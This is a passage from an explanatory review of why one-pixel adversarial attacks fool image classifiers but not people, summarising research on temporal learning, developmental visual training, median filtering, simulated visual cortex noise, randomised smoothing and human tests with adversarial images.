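Many recent systems use a contrastive method, which replaces these conditions with a comparison. The network turns each frame into a list of numbers, z. Two frames from the same clip form a matching pair, and frames from other clips serve as non-matching examples. The similarity of two frames is the sum of the products of their numbers, written z · z′. For a frame z, its match z⁺ and non-matching frames z₁, z₂ and so on, the network minimises

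−ln [ exp(z · z⁺) / (exp(z · z⁺) + exp(z · z₁) + exp(z · z₂) + …) ].

Suppose the slow feature is the whole representation and the dog and cat appear in separate clips. Two dog frames have a similarity of 1, and a dog frame and a cat frame have a similarity of −1. With one non-matching frame, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻²), or 0.13. A constant representation makes all frames equally similar and gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, so the non-matching frames prevent the network from settling on a constant. With the flickering feature, neighbouring dog frames have a similarity of −1, and the loss is 0.69 if the cat frame also has a similarity of −1 to the dog frame, or 2.13 if it has a similarity of 1.

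### Swapping objects during an eye movement

In *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex*, Li and DiCarlo (2008) tested whether the brain uses timing in this way. They recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual pathway where neurons respond to particular objects despite changes in position and size.

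*The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* describes an experiment in which a monkey looked freely at a blank screen until an object appeared above or below its centre of gaze, then moved its eyes to the object. At one of the two positions, the experimenters always swapped the object for a different one during the eye movement, so the monkey might start moving its eyes towards object P and land on object N. At the other position, the object stayed the same as a control.

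If the brain links successive views, this experience should teach it that P at the swapped position and N at the centre are the same thing. As this predicts, neurons that had preferred P to N lost some of that preference or reversed it, and the change was specific to those objects and that position. Li and DiCarlo found that the effect grew with experience and was statistically significant in single neurons after one hour. They extended the work to size tolerance in *Unsupervised Natural Visual Experience Rapidly Reshapes Size-Invariant Object Representation* (2010).

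David Cox, James DiCarlo and colleagues had already run a similar experiment on people in 2005. *Temporal Contiguity Training Influences Behavioral and Neural Measures of Viewpoint Tolerance* describes the procedure. An object appeared to the left or right of the point where participants were looking, and they moved their eyes to it. In half of the trials, it changed into another object while their eyes were moving. Participants did not notice the swaps, but afterwards they were worse at recognising the trained objects across positions.

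How much this effect can explain depends on its size. *Suppression of Face Perception during Saccadic Eye Movements* calls the loss drastic, whereas Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, put it at about 3% of performance. The first paper also notes that the picture shown before the eye movement could have confounded the result by interfering with perception of the one shown after it.

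Jia and colleagues tested this idea for tolerance to size in an online experiment with 174 people. Participants saw pairs of pictures in quick succession, with each picture shown for a tenth of a second. One picture in each pair showed a face about 2 degrees wide, and the other showed a face about 4 degrees wide. Some participants saw the same face at both sizes, as they would in real life, while for others the face changed along with its size. Between blocks of 400 pairs, participants had to say which of two faces they had just seen.

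People got worse at telling the two large faces apart after seeing swapped pairs, and better after seeing unswapped pairs. A third group saw unswapped pairs first and then swapped pairs, and their performance improved and then declined. The effects levelled off after about 800 pairs. A model based on the recordings from monkeys' neurons largely predicted the direction, size and timing of these changes, so the two sets of results may reflect the same process, even though the changes in the neurons had seemed much larger, at about 25% per hour of exposure.

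These experiments show that adult vision keeps adjusting its tolerance based on the order in which views appear, which is hard to reconcile with a fully hard-wired system. They are weaker evidence about how that tolerance first develops. Justin Wood and Samantha Wood studied this in 2018 by raising newborn chicks with virtual objects, and concluded that the chicks needed to see smoothly moving objects to develop invariant recognition.

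The learning was also specific. Jia and colleagues found little or no change for faces that participants had not seen in the pairs, or for the same faces at a smaller size. Han and colleagues would call this example-based invariance, but people also recognise a new Korean letter at a new size after one look. Supporters of the learning view can reply that thousands of familiar objects share edges, corners and curves, so tolerance learned for those features would carry over to new shapes. Biscione and Bowers found a similar effect in networks, which tolerated shifts in the position of unfamiliar objects after training on ImageNet. Jia and colleagues used only a few faces and at most two hours of exposure, so their experiment could not have shown such a broad effect.

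### Training a network on video

If moving scenes make human vision robust, video should also help a network. In *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations* (2022), Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues tested this by training a ResNet-50 with VITO, a contrastive method. The network learned to match frames from the same 2.56-second clip. Training also randomly cropped, flipped, blurred and recoloured the frames, so motion was not the only source of variation. An added component learned which regions of one frame helped to match it with the other. A version with a slightly different title appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2023.

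One test starts with the clearest frame of an object in a video and moves to frames further in time from it, where the object is harder to recognise. Another, ImageNet-A, consists of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The comparison includes DINO, which learns from still pictures without labels, and CycleCon, an earlier method for learning from video.

| Accuracy | Clearest frame | Largest distance in time | ImageNet-A |
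|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled ImageNet photographs | 67.7% | 52.4% | 2.2% |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet | 65.2% | 51.6% | 2.1% |
| DINO, still pictures | 65.2% | 52.0% | 5.0% |
| CycleCon, video | 50.4% | 30.1% | 0.4% |
| VITO, video | 70.6% | 57.2% | 5.4% |

VITO had the highest accuracy on all three tests, but the results do not clearly show that training on video made it more tolerant of change. Its accuracy fell by 13.4 points between the clearest frame and the hardest ones, while the accuracy of DINO, which was trained without video, fell by 13.2 points. The evidence is stronger for photographs with simulated fog, motion blur and similar distortions. At the highest severity, VITO lost about 10 percentage points less accuracy than the network trained on labelled photographs. On tests that require using shape, its mistakes were also more like people's than those of any other network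 in the comparison, including one with adversarial training.

The choice of videos mattered a great deal. Parthasarathy and colleagues searched for clips whose titles named one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then used a classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs to discard clips in which it did not find the named object. Only 1.18 million of 5 million clips remained. The network trained without labels, but the selection of its videos depended on them. R3M, a model that learned from head-camera videos of everyday activities and their descriptions, was only 13% accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs and did badly on the shape tests. Learning from motion is evidently not enough if the videos show too few of the objects in the test.

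### Starting with blurred, faint and colourless pictures

A baby's visual experience also differs from a classifier's because newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) investigated whether this poor early vision makes later vision more robust. They used labelled still pictures, so any benefit could not come from motion.

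Lu and colleagues combined measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25 into a schedule for altering the training pictures. In the version they used most, each pass through the training set represented two months of life. They altered three aspects of each picture:

- They blurred it to match the sharpness of vision at that age. For a picture 224 pixels wide, very poor early vision corresponds to a blur with a spread of about 9 pixels.
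- They reduced contrast by splitting the picture into wave patterns of different fineness and removing the weakest. For a newborn, the cut-off was about a ten-thousandth of the power of the strongest wave.
- They mixed the colour picture with a grey copy, and increased the share of colour with age.

Early training on blurred pictures could discourage reliance on single pixels, because the network can't learn to use a detail that the blur has almost removed. If one pixel becomes brighter by half the brightness range, a blur with a spread of 9 pixels reduces the change at that pixel to about 0.001 of the range, or a quarter of one of the 255 brightness levels. However, the network gets sharp pictures later in training, and Lu and colleagues ran all their tests on pictures without these filters.

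Contrast mattered most, although earlier research had concentrated on blur. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34. Adding only the blur schedule raised it to 0.41, blur and colour together to 0.44, the contrast schedule alone to 0.73, and all three to 0.85. Lu and colleagues explain the effect of contrast by noting that strong, coarse waves carry an object's overall structure, whereas weak ones mostly carry texture.

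When Lu and colleagues shuffled the ages but kept the same range of blur, contrast and colour, the network ended up with a lower shape bias. The full schedule, with the ages in order, also roughly doubled accuracy under severe noise, blur and bad weather, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 4 percentage points. A milder version raised accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2 points and still doubled shape bias.

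Some evidence from children also supports this idea. Some babies are born with cataracts, which cloud the lenses of their eyes. Surgeons can remove the cataracts, but the children can have lasting trouble recognising how the features of a face are arranged. One explanation is that they missed the blurred stage, because their vision was already fairly sharp by the time they had the surgery. But they also went months or longer without patterned vision, which could explain the problems by itself.

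### Separating motion from early blur

In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025), Cai, Lin and colleagues tested motion and early visual limits in the same study. The paper was published at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2026. The training videos circled about 4,500 objects in ten categories, such as chairs, bicycles and teddy bears. One network began with nearly grey pictures that gradually gained colour, and another began with blurred pictures that became sharper. A third learned to match neighbouring frames of a video. A fourth, CATDiet, combined all three methods.

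They measured robustness on pictures with 15 kinds of distortion, including noise, blur and simulated weather. For each kind, they divided the network's error rate by AlexNet's, and they averaged the results. A network that matches AlexNet scores 100%, and lower scores are better.

| Training | Distortion error | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grey to colour | 84.8% | 68.5% |
| Blurred to sharp | 86.9% | 55.8% |
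| Matching neighbouring frames | 86.2% | 60.9% |
| All three (CATDiet) | 72.0% | 72.9% |

Motion alone was about as useful as either of the other two methods, and combining the three was much better than using any one of them. The order of the colour stages mattered here too: the distortion error was 90.8% for a network trained in full colour from the start, 87.3% when the stages came in random order, and 94.1% when they ran backwards.

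The third method less clearly tests motion in the ordinary sense. Cai and colleagues took only ten frames from each circle around an object, so neighbouring frames showed it from angles about 36 degrees apart. Halving or doubling this gap in a later version of the method barely changed the results. This suggests the network benefited more from different views of an object than from smooth change between them.

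Real views still helped more than artificial ones. When Cai and colleagues replaced every other frame with a distorted copy of a real view, the distortion error rose only from 58.4% to 60.4%. It rose to 73.0% when all the views of an object were distorted copies of a single frame, since these copies can't show sides of the object that are hidden in that frame.

### Video from a child's point of view

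The videos in these tests are still unlike a child's experience, because each shows one large object in the middle of the frame. Several groups have instead used SAYCam, which contains recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by three children aged 6 to 32 months. Cai and colleagues took about 35,000 frames from one child's recordings. They trained networks with CombDiet, which uses the CATDiet stages for the first 30% of training and ordinary sharp, colourful frames for the rest. CombDiet also matches neighbouring frames throughout training. They compared it with standard self-supervised training using DINO and the contrastive method SimCLR.

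| | Distortion error on the child's video: standard → CombDiet | Distortion error on ImageNet photographs: standard → CombDiet |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, ResNet | 85.7% → 77.1% | 71.3% → 64.8% |
| SimCLR, vision transformer | 86.9% → 79.0% | 77.0% → 71.5% |
| DINO, ResNet | 91.8% → 80.4% | 77.4% → 66.7% |
| DINO, vision transformer | 79.6% → 76.0% | 70.2% → 70.3% |

The new training improved seven of the eight results and hardly changed the eighth. We can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from motion, because the standard networks had neither the staged pictures nor the matching of neighbouring frames. One hint comes from a version of CombDiet with the stages in random order. With SimCLR and a ResNet, its distortion error on the child's video was 86.4%, no better than with standard training. Cai and colleagues present this version as a test of order alone. If it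 kept the matching of neighbouring frames, the matching didn't help here without the right order.

The order of a child's experience may also help, independently of blur. According to *ModelVsBaby*, an Indiana University project that compares infants and machines, the content of the youngest infants' video changes slowly, which may make self-supervised learning more stable. Researchers there compared training in order of the children's ages with training in reverse or disrupted order.

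However, a visual system must not become so tolerant that it loses useful information. A child who recognises a ball at any distance can also tell a big ball from a small one. Batsell, Tsutsui and Wen (2025) point out in *Learning Through Little Eyes* that infants learn to distinguish colours, sizes and textures within their first two years. Earlier work on one well-known model of infant learning had tested only whether the model recognised classes of objects, so Batsell and colleagues built a benchmark to test these other abilities.

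### What persists besides the object

The main theoretical objection is that other things besides the object stay the same from one frame to the next. If the dog in the earlier example is always on a lawn and the cat is always on a sofa, the background persists as long as the animal does. A network that records only "lawn" or "sofa" gets the same contrastive loss, 0.13, as one that records the animal. The dog's fur also persists as long as its outline, so the method gives the network no particular reason to prefer shape to texture. A learner needs more variety to separate these cues, such as the same dog in many places, and a child's life provides much more of it than a set of short clips does.

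The networks trained on the child's video still relied heavily on texture. On pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, CombDiet networks classified by shape in only 19 to 45% of scored cases. This score covered three classes and used a different denominator from the usual one, so it is not directly comparable with people's 96%. On black silhouettes, where guessing gives 33%, replacing standard training with CombDiet lowered the SimCLR ResNet's score from 54% to 41% but raised the DINO vision transformer's from 51% to 62%. Video and staged input can evidently reduce errors on distorted pictures without reliably teaching a network to recognise shapes.

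### From random damage to chosen changes

Most of these gains, like those from the blurring that Zhang added to networks, are on randomly damaged pictures, not on changes chosen to fool the network. Suppose one in a thousand one-pixel changes would fool a network on a given picture. Testing one random change would produce an error only 0.1% of the time, so the network would look very robust, but a search with 40,000 random tries would almost certainly find a change that fools it. Training could therefore greatly improve a network's average performance on damaged pictures and still leave enough weak points for an attack.

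Lu and colleagues included attacks that use the network's own filters to choose the changes. Their training raised accuracy from 17% to 40% against an attack that takes one step in the most harmful direction, and from 11% to 39% against a stronger attack that takes several smaller steps. But they limited the change at each pixel to 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of one brightness level, which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. The one-pixel attack changes its chosen pixel by about half the brightness range. These results don't show whether the gains would survive stronger attacks designed with full knowledge of the training method.

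The closest test to a one-pixel change used impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. At the highest noise level, the network trained on the developmental schedule was about three times as accurate as the ordinary one and about twice as accurate as networks with adversarial training. The adversarially trained networks, however, did well against related attacks whose changes were chosen to fool the network. The noise result is encouraging because impulse noise alters single pixels by large amounts, but the pixels are selected at random.

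Learning from motion also doesn't fully explain why the one-pixel attack fails on people, because the attack uses a still picture. During training, a feature that responds to a passing speck scores badly because the speck soon disappears. In an altered photograph, the speck lasts as long as the dog does. Years of watching moving scenes could have left people with features that hardly respond to specks, which would explain why the label stays the same. But when someone plainly sees the speck and still says "dog", persistence can't distinguish the speck from the dog, so something else must lead the visual system to treat the speck as irrelevant.

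## The view that people discount stray marks as noise

According to this view, people take an isolated speck to be something separate from the object, such as dirt, glare or a faulty screen, and judge the object by the rest of the picture. This would explain why someone who plainly sees the speck still says "dog". People work out which parts of the picture come from the animal and which come from the mark, while a standard classifier has labels only for the animal.

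### Two causes for one picture

Suppose a small picture looks like a dog except for one bright green pixel. It must show either a dog or a frog, and the two are equally common. The following numbers are invented.

- Apart from the green pixel, the picture is 1,000 times as probable for a dog as for a frog.
- Such an isolated pixel is extremely rare in clean pictures of either animal. It occurs in one frog picture in 10 billion and one dog picture in a million billion.
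- One picture in 100 has a stray mark. The mark can fall on any of about 1,000 pixels and have any of about 1,000 distinguishable colours, so it has one chance in a million of looking like this one. This particular mark therefore occurs in one picture in 100 million, whatever the animal.

Multiplying the two kinds of evidence gives the relative weight of each explanation.

| Explanation | Fit to the rest of the picture | Chance of the green pixel, per 10 billion | Weight |
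|---|---|---|---|
| A dog, no mark | 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| A frog, no mark | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A dog and a mark | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| A frog and a mark | 1 | 100 | 100 |

With only the first two explanations available, the answer is "frog" with 99% probability. Adding the other two changes it to "dog" with 99.9% probability, the same as if the pixel had been left out.

A classifier without a label for marks is limited to the first two rows, because softmax divides all the probability among the object classes. The green pixel is nearly impossible with either animal, but the result depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, and the pixel is 100,000 times more probable with a frog than with a dog. In softmax scores, the rest of the picture puts "dog" ahead by 6.9 points and the pixel takes away 11.5. If the pixel can also be explained as a stray mark, it is about equally probable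 with either animal and takes away only 0.01.

The conclusion holds even if marks are rare. In this example, "dog" remains the more probable answer as long as at least about one picture in 10 million has a mark. But the speck must fit the object poorly, unlike a dark pixel that serves as the eye of a tiny face.

A network's hidden layers could learn to discount specks in a similar way if its training pictures contained specks and still had the correct labels, but training on clean photographs does little to teach this.

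There is little direct evidence that people make this inference about specks. The closest may be a demonstration that the psychologist Albert Bregman published in 1981. Fragments of the letter B are hard to read, but become easy when a visible ink blot covers the gaps. The blot adds no part of any letter and only shows why parts are missing. People evidently do separate an object from something lying over it, although a large blot is very different from a single pixel.

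### Removing specks with a median filter

A simple program can discount specks without any inference. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a patch around it, usually 3 by 3 pixels. If eight pixels in the patch have a value of 100 and the altered one has a value of 255, the median is 100 and the speck disappears. Averaging would leave a faint smudge, because the mean is about 117.

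Even an attacker who knows about the filter can have little effect by changing one pixel. Changing one of nine values moves the median by at most one place in the sorted list. If the values are 92, 95, 97, 99, 100, 102, 104, 107 and 110, raising the 92 to 255 moves the median from 100 to 102. The change can be large only where neighbouring values differ greatly, such as at a sharp edge.

*Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks* tested the filter on three networks of the types that Su and colleagues had attacked. For each network, the attack ran on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and did not take the filter into account. The table also shows a second defence, which added slight random noise to the whole picture.

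| | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled pictures that the attack fooled | 358 | 382 | 527 |
| Correct again after median filtering | 203 (57%) | 242 (63%) | 364 (69%) |
| Correct again after added noise | 160 (45%) | 133 (35%) | 182 (35%) |

The filter removed the visible speck every time, so the remaining errors probably come from the other detail it removed. A whisker one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a 3 by 3 patch, so the filter erases it, and the corner of a square fills only four, so the filter rounds it off. On a picture 32 pixels wide, such a patch covers the same share of the width as a 21-pixel patch on a 224-pixel photograph. The filter also spoiled some correct answers on pictures that the attack had failed to change, but the study includes no count of them.

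This loss matters less in larger pictures. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), one entrant put a median filter in front of several networks and reports that the filter did not reduce accuracy on clean pictures.

The filter works much less well when an attack changes many pixels. If every value in a patch rises by 8, so does the median. In *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024), median filtering restored the original label for 98% of pictures altered by a pixel attack, but only 9% of those altered by DeepFool, which makes a small change across the whole picture. The average across all the attacks compared was 35.7%. Thin lines fall between these two cases. In *Adversarial Scratches* (2022), a 3 by 3 filter recovered 77.1% of photographs on which an attack had drawn three coloured curves.

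An attacker can also take the filter into account when searching for a change that fools the network. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) did this with a 2 by 2 filter on CIFAR-10 and found a successful change for every picture it tried. On handwritten digits, the attack did not need larger changes when the filter was larger.

People can see both the whisker and the speck, so they clearly do something else. *Evaluation of Defense Methods Against the One-Pixel Attack on Deep Neural Networks* summarises a more selective method by Liu, Tso and colleagues, which replaces a pixel only when it differs too much from its neighbours. It protected 90 to 92% of pictures against attacks that changed one to 15 pixels. The method leaves most fine detail alone, but a pixel's difference from its neighbours can't show whether a bright dot is a fault in the picture or the glint in a dog's eye, which a person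 can decide using what they know about dogs.

### How people and networks cope with noise

If people have a general ability to separate objects from marks, they should also cope with kinds of noise they have never seen. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three networks on 12 kinds of altered picture. Participants saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, then 200 milliseconds of visual noise to limit further processing, and clicked on one of 16 categories. Most experiments had five or six participants, and there were 82,880 trials in all.

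People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better on everything else, and much better on uniform noise, which adds a different random amount to the brightness of each pixel. As the noise got stronger, people kept spreading their answers fairly evenly over the categories, while the networks increasingly favoured a few. ResNet-152 labelled almost every picture with strong uniform noise "bottle". One would expect this from a system that has to attribute noise to some kind of object, but it doesn't prove that this was the cause.

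Geirhos and colleagues then trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on altered pictures. Each network beat people by a wide margin on the kind of alteration it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise (also called impulse noise) scored close to the guessing rate of 6.25% on uniform noise, and vice versa, although the two look much alike to people. Training on more kinds of alteration hardly helped. Networks trained on every kind of alteration except one of these two scored only 11 to 14% on the missing one, while a network trained on it scored over 70%.

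These networks seem to have learned what an object looks like under a particular kind of noise, rather than that noise is irrelevant to what the object is. Geirhos and colleagues note that rain and snow hardly interfere with people's recognition, and that someone who has never seen confetti can still recognise things at a carnival. However, they did not test people on salt-and-pepper noise, and suggested only from informal comparisons that people would do about as well on it as on uniform noise. People also have a lifetime's experience of rain, dirty windows and bad screens, so their tolerance may come partly from training on many kinds of noise. Even the lowest nonzero level of salt-and-pepper noise altered 10% of the pixels, which would be about 100 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, far more than a one-pixel change.

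Later models have largely closed the gap in accuracy. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and other colleagues found that the best models, several of them trained on far larger collections, beat people on most of the tests with altered pictures. The models still got different pictures wrong than people did. Smaller networks with ordinary training still do poorly, as Lu and colleagues' test with impulse noise showed.

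### A simulated visual cortex

People's tolerance to noise could also come from noise in their own brains. A neuron responds slightly differently each time the same picture appears, so later stages of vision can't depend on any single response. Dapello, Marques and colleagues tested whether similar noise would help a network in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020). They had noticed that networks were harder to fool if they better predicted the responses of neurons in monkeys' primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. The correlation was 0.85 across 30 networks, with predictions tested on 102 neurons.

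They replaced the first layers of ResNet50 with a simulated V1, which processes the picture in three steps:

- It applies 512 fixed filters that respond to small striped patterns. Their angles, sizes and fineness follow measurements of neurons in V1.
- Half of the units set negative responses to zero. The other half respond to a striped pattern wherever exactly its light and dark bars fall.
- It adds random noise to each response, with a variance equal to the response itself. The average response to a picture is 0.324 nerve impulses in 25 milliseconds, so the typical noise is √0.324, or 0.57, which is larger than the response. The rest of the network has to combine many units to get a reliable signal.

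The attacks in this test were very weak. Those that capped the change at each pixel let it vary by at most between a quarter of a brightness level and one full level. The row for the simulated V1 without noise combines the full model's accuracy with the changes that Dapello and colleagues measured when they removed the noise.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | Clean pictures | Randomly damaged pictures | Attacked pictures |
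|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet50 | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| Training on noisy and repainted pictures | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| Simulated V1 | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| Simulated V1 without noise | 74.3% | 41.5% | 20.5% |

Most of the gain against attacks disappeared without the noise. But adding the same noise to an ordinary ResNet50 produced less than half of the improvement, so the gain depended on the filters and the noise together. More than half of the gain remained when Dapello and colleagues switched off the noise during the attack, so the noise did more than confuse the attacker. Training with it had led the later layers to use features that small changes disturb less.

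Matching the filters to real neurons contributed much less. When Dapello and colleagues drew the filters' properties evenly from the same range instead of copying the proportions found in V1, accuracy barely changed. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reports a clearer effect in a noise-free version tested on smaller pictures, where ignoring the natural proportions reduced robustness to random damage by 8.72% in relative terms. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) reports a benefit from also simulating the stages of vision before the cortex, again without added noise in the models for small pictures. Biological filters may therefore help somewhat with random damage, but they do not account for most of the gain against attacks.

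The gain against attacks also shrinks when the attacks get stronger. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and let the attack change each pixel by up to eight brightness levels, a common standard. (Jingtong Su is not the Su of the one-pixel attack.) They also tried replacing the simulated V1 with wavelets, a mathematical method that breaks a picture into wave patterns of different sizes and uses no measurements from monkeys. In the table, "plain noise" means noise with the same spread for every unit.

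| First stage | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated V1, no noise | 64.4% | 0.9% |
| Simulated V1, plain noise | 64.1% | 0.0% |
| Simulated V1, neuron-like noise | 58.7% | 9.5% |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Wavelets, plain noise | 50.8% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary network, adversarial training | 58.1% | 31.5% |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so the simulated V1 offered little protection at this strength. The networks with noise were more accurate under a second set of attacks, which should have been harder to resist, and the simulated V1 reached 27.6%. The randomness may have interfered with those attacks, so the lower figures are safer to rely on.

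Neither kind of filter resisted attack without noise, and plain noise helped the wavelets but not the simulated V1. The gain evidently depends on combining noise with suitable filters, which need not copy a monkey's neurons. However, the striped filters in the simulated V1 are closely related to wavelets, so the brain's general design may be useful even if the exact measurements of its neurons are not. Su and Kempe used one small network and one collection of pictures, and neither they nor Dapello and colleagues tried a one-pixel attack.

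### A guarantee from added noise

Randomised smoothing uses noise without imitating biology. A program makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common label. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved how much the picture can change without changing that label.

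The noise comes from a bell curve with a spread of σ, so the possible noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. A change to the picture moves the whole cloud. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that most of the votes must stay the same, whatever the network does with individual copies. If a share p of the copies, more than half, receive the label "dog", that label keeps its majority against every change with an L2 size below

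σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies below.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1 and the network labels 97.7% of the copies "dog". This share corresponds to two standard deviations, so the guarantee covers changes with an L2 size of up to 0.5 × 2 = 1. A typical one-pixel change has an L2 size of about 0.88. At worst, it could reduce the vote for "dog" to 59%, and the answer would stay the same.

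Such a large majority is hard to get, because noise with a spread of half the brightness range hides much of the picture. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 49% of the photographs against all changes up to a size of 0.5, but a typical one-pixel change is larger than that. The program also estimates the vote from a sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

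The formula helps explain why added noise did badly in the CIFAR-10 test of defences. That method used a single noisy copy with a spread of only 0.05. Even if 99.9% of all possible copies had received the correct label, the guarantee would have covered only changes up to about 0.15.

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi adapted the method in 2019 to attacks that change only a few pixels. Their program hides most of the pixels in each copy instead of adding noise to all of them. If each copy shows a random 100 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, an altered pixel appears in fewer than 10% of the copies. If 65% of the copies originally received the label "dog", at least 55% still will, whatever the pixel's new colour. Here too the protection comes from the vote and not from any resemblance to the brain. The result is still close to what this view claims about people, because the answer depends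 on the rest of the picture. A person can also point to the speck, which the program never identifies.

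## The view that people can be fooled too and the comparison is unequal

The four explanations so far assume that people resist the changes that fool a network. Sceptics argue that nobody has attacked a person's vision as thoroughly as researchers attack networks, so people may have similar weak points that no one has found. If so, the one-pixel attack may mainly show that such points are easier to find in a network than in a brain.

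### Unequal access and unequal answers

An attacker who has a copy of a network can calculate from its filters which change to each pixel would do the most harm. Nobody knows a brain's connections well enough to do the same to a person. The one-pixel attack doesn't need such knowledge, but it can take 40,000 trials on one picture. At three seconds per trial, a person would need more than 33 hours, and would remember the original picture after the first few trials.

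People also give answers rather than probabilities. The search relies on small drops in the probability the network gives to the correct label, for example from 99% to 98%. An experimenter would need roughly 2,300 answers to each version of the picture to have an 80% chance of detecting such a drop in people's answers at the usual level of significance.

Experimenters therefore test people on random changes, or on changes designed to fool some network. Neither is a good way to find weak points specific to people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) cite an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, that makes some mistakes on noisy pictures must also be open to adversarial perturbations. People do make such mistakes, so by this argument they have weak points too. But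 the argument doesn't imply that people and networks share weak points, or that changing one pixel would be enough to fool a person.

The comparison is also unequal because a person can answer "a dog with a dot on it", while a classifier has to pick one label from its list. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that people distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier can't express this difference, so its "frog" may mean only that "frog" fits the picture slightly better than the other labels. People may also look at the picture for as long as they like.

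These points don't explain every failure. Azulay and Weiss changed the network's label for up to nearly 30% of photographs by shifting them one pixel, without searching for a shift that would fool it, and a person could easily take the same test. A limited list of labels doesn't force an error, since someone who is shown a dog and has to choose between "dog" and "frog" can still choose "dog". Experiments on people are needed to find out how much the inequalities matter.

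### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tried to reduce the differences between people and networks. They designed their changes to fool ten convolutional networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also added a layer in front of the networks to blur the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does. Pixel values changed by up to 32 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, enough for people to notice.

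The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten bursts of visual noise. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Besides unaltered and attacked pictures, there were two controls:

- In one control, Elsayed and colleagues turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The amount of change stayed the same, but the pattern now fooled networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.
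- In the other, neither label was correct. For example, participants saw an airplane altered towards "dog" and had to call it a cat or a dog.

When neither label was correct, participants chose the attacker's label more than half the time, so the changes biased them toward that label and did not merely make the pictures harder to see. When the correct label was available, participants made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on pictures with the upside-down pattern.

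The effect on people was small. Veerabadran and colleagues report an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of participants, so it is probably the same data and not an independent replication. They estimate that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down pattern. With cats and dogs, 22 of 35 participants were less accurate on the attacked pictures. The attacks succeeded 57 to 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to design them.

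Most participants therefore leaned slightly towards the network's mistake, but only a few answers in a hundred changed. Some of those errors may have come from alterations that hid useful details in the pictures. In a version of the cat and dog test without a time limit, people still made more mistakes on attacked pictures (13.5%) than on the controls (8.9%).

Elsayed and colleagues report that the changes generally did not fool people who had unlimited time, and offer two explanations. With more time, signals from later visual areas back to earlier ones may correct the error, in which case people really are more robust. Or people may still be vulnerable to other changes, which an attacker can't find using networks that lack this feedback.

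### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can tell what a network will mistake a picture for. In most of their eight experiments, they told participants that a machine had labelled the pictures, sometimes in surprising ways, and asked them to guess its answer. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns that show no real object but that a network confidently labels as one. One was a golden blob that a network had labelled "bagel". When participants chose between the network's label and a random one, they picked the network's 74% of the time.

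One experiment used an attack closer to a one-pixel change. It altered about 2% of a photograph's pixels, all in one corner, and could make a network label a subway train "milk can". Participants again did well at guessing the network's label. But the altered patch sometimes looked like a small version of the wrong object, which a single pixel cannot do.

In these experiments, people recognised what had misled the network without being misled themselves. With altered handwritten digits, for example, participants had to set aside the digit they saw and pick another. In one version, participants simply answered the question "What is this?", but the images were fooling images, which have no correct answer that an attack could make people get wrong.

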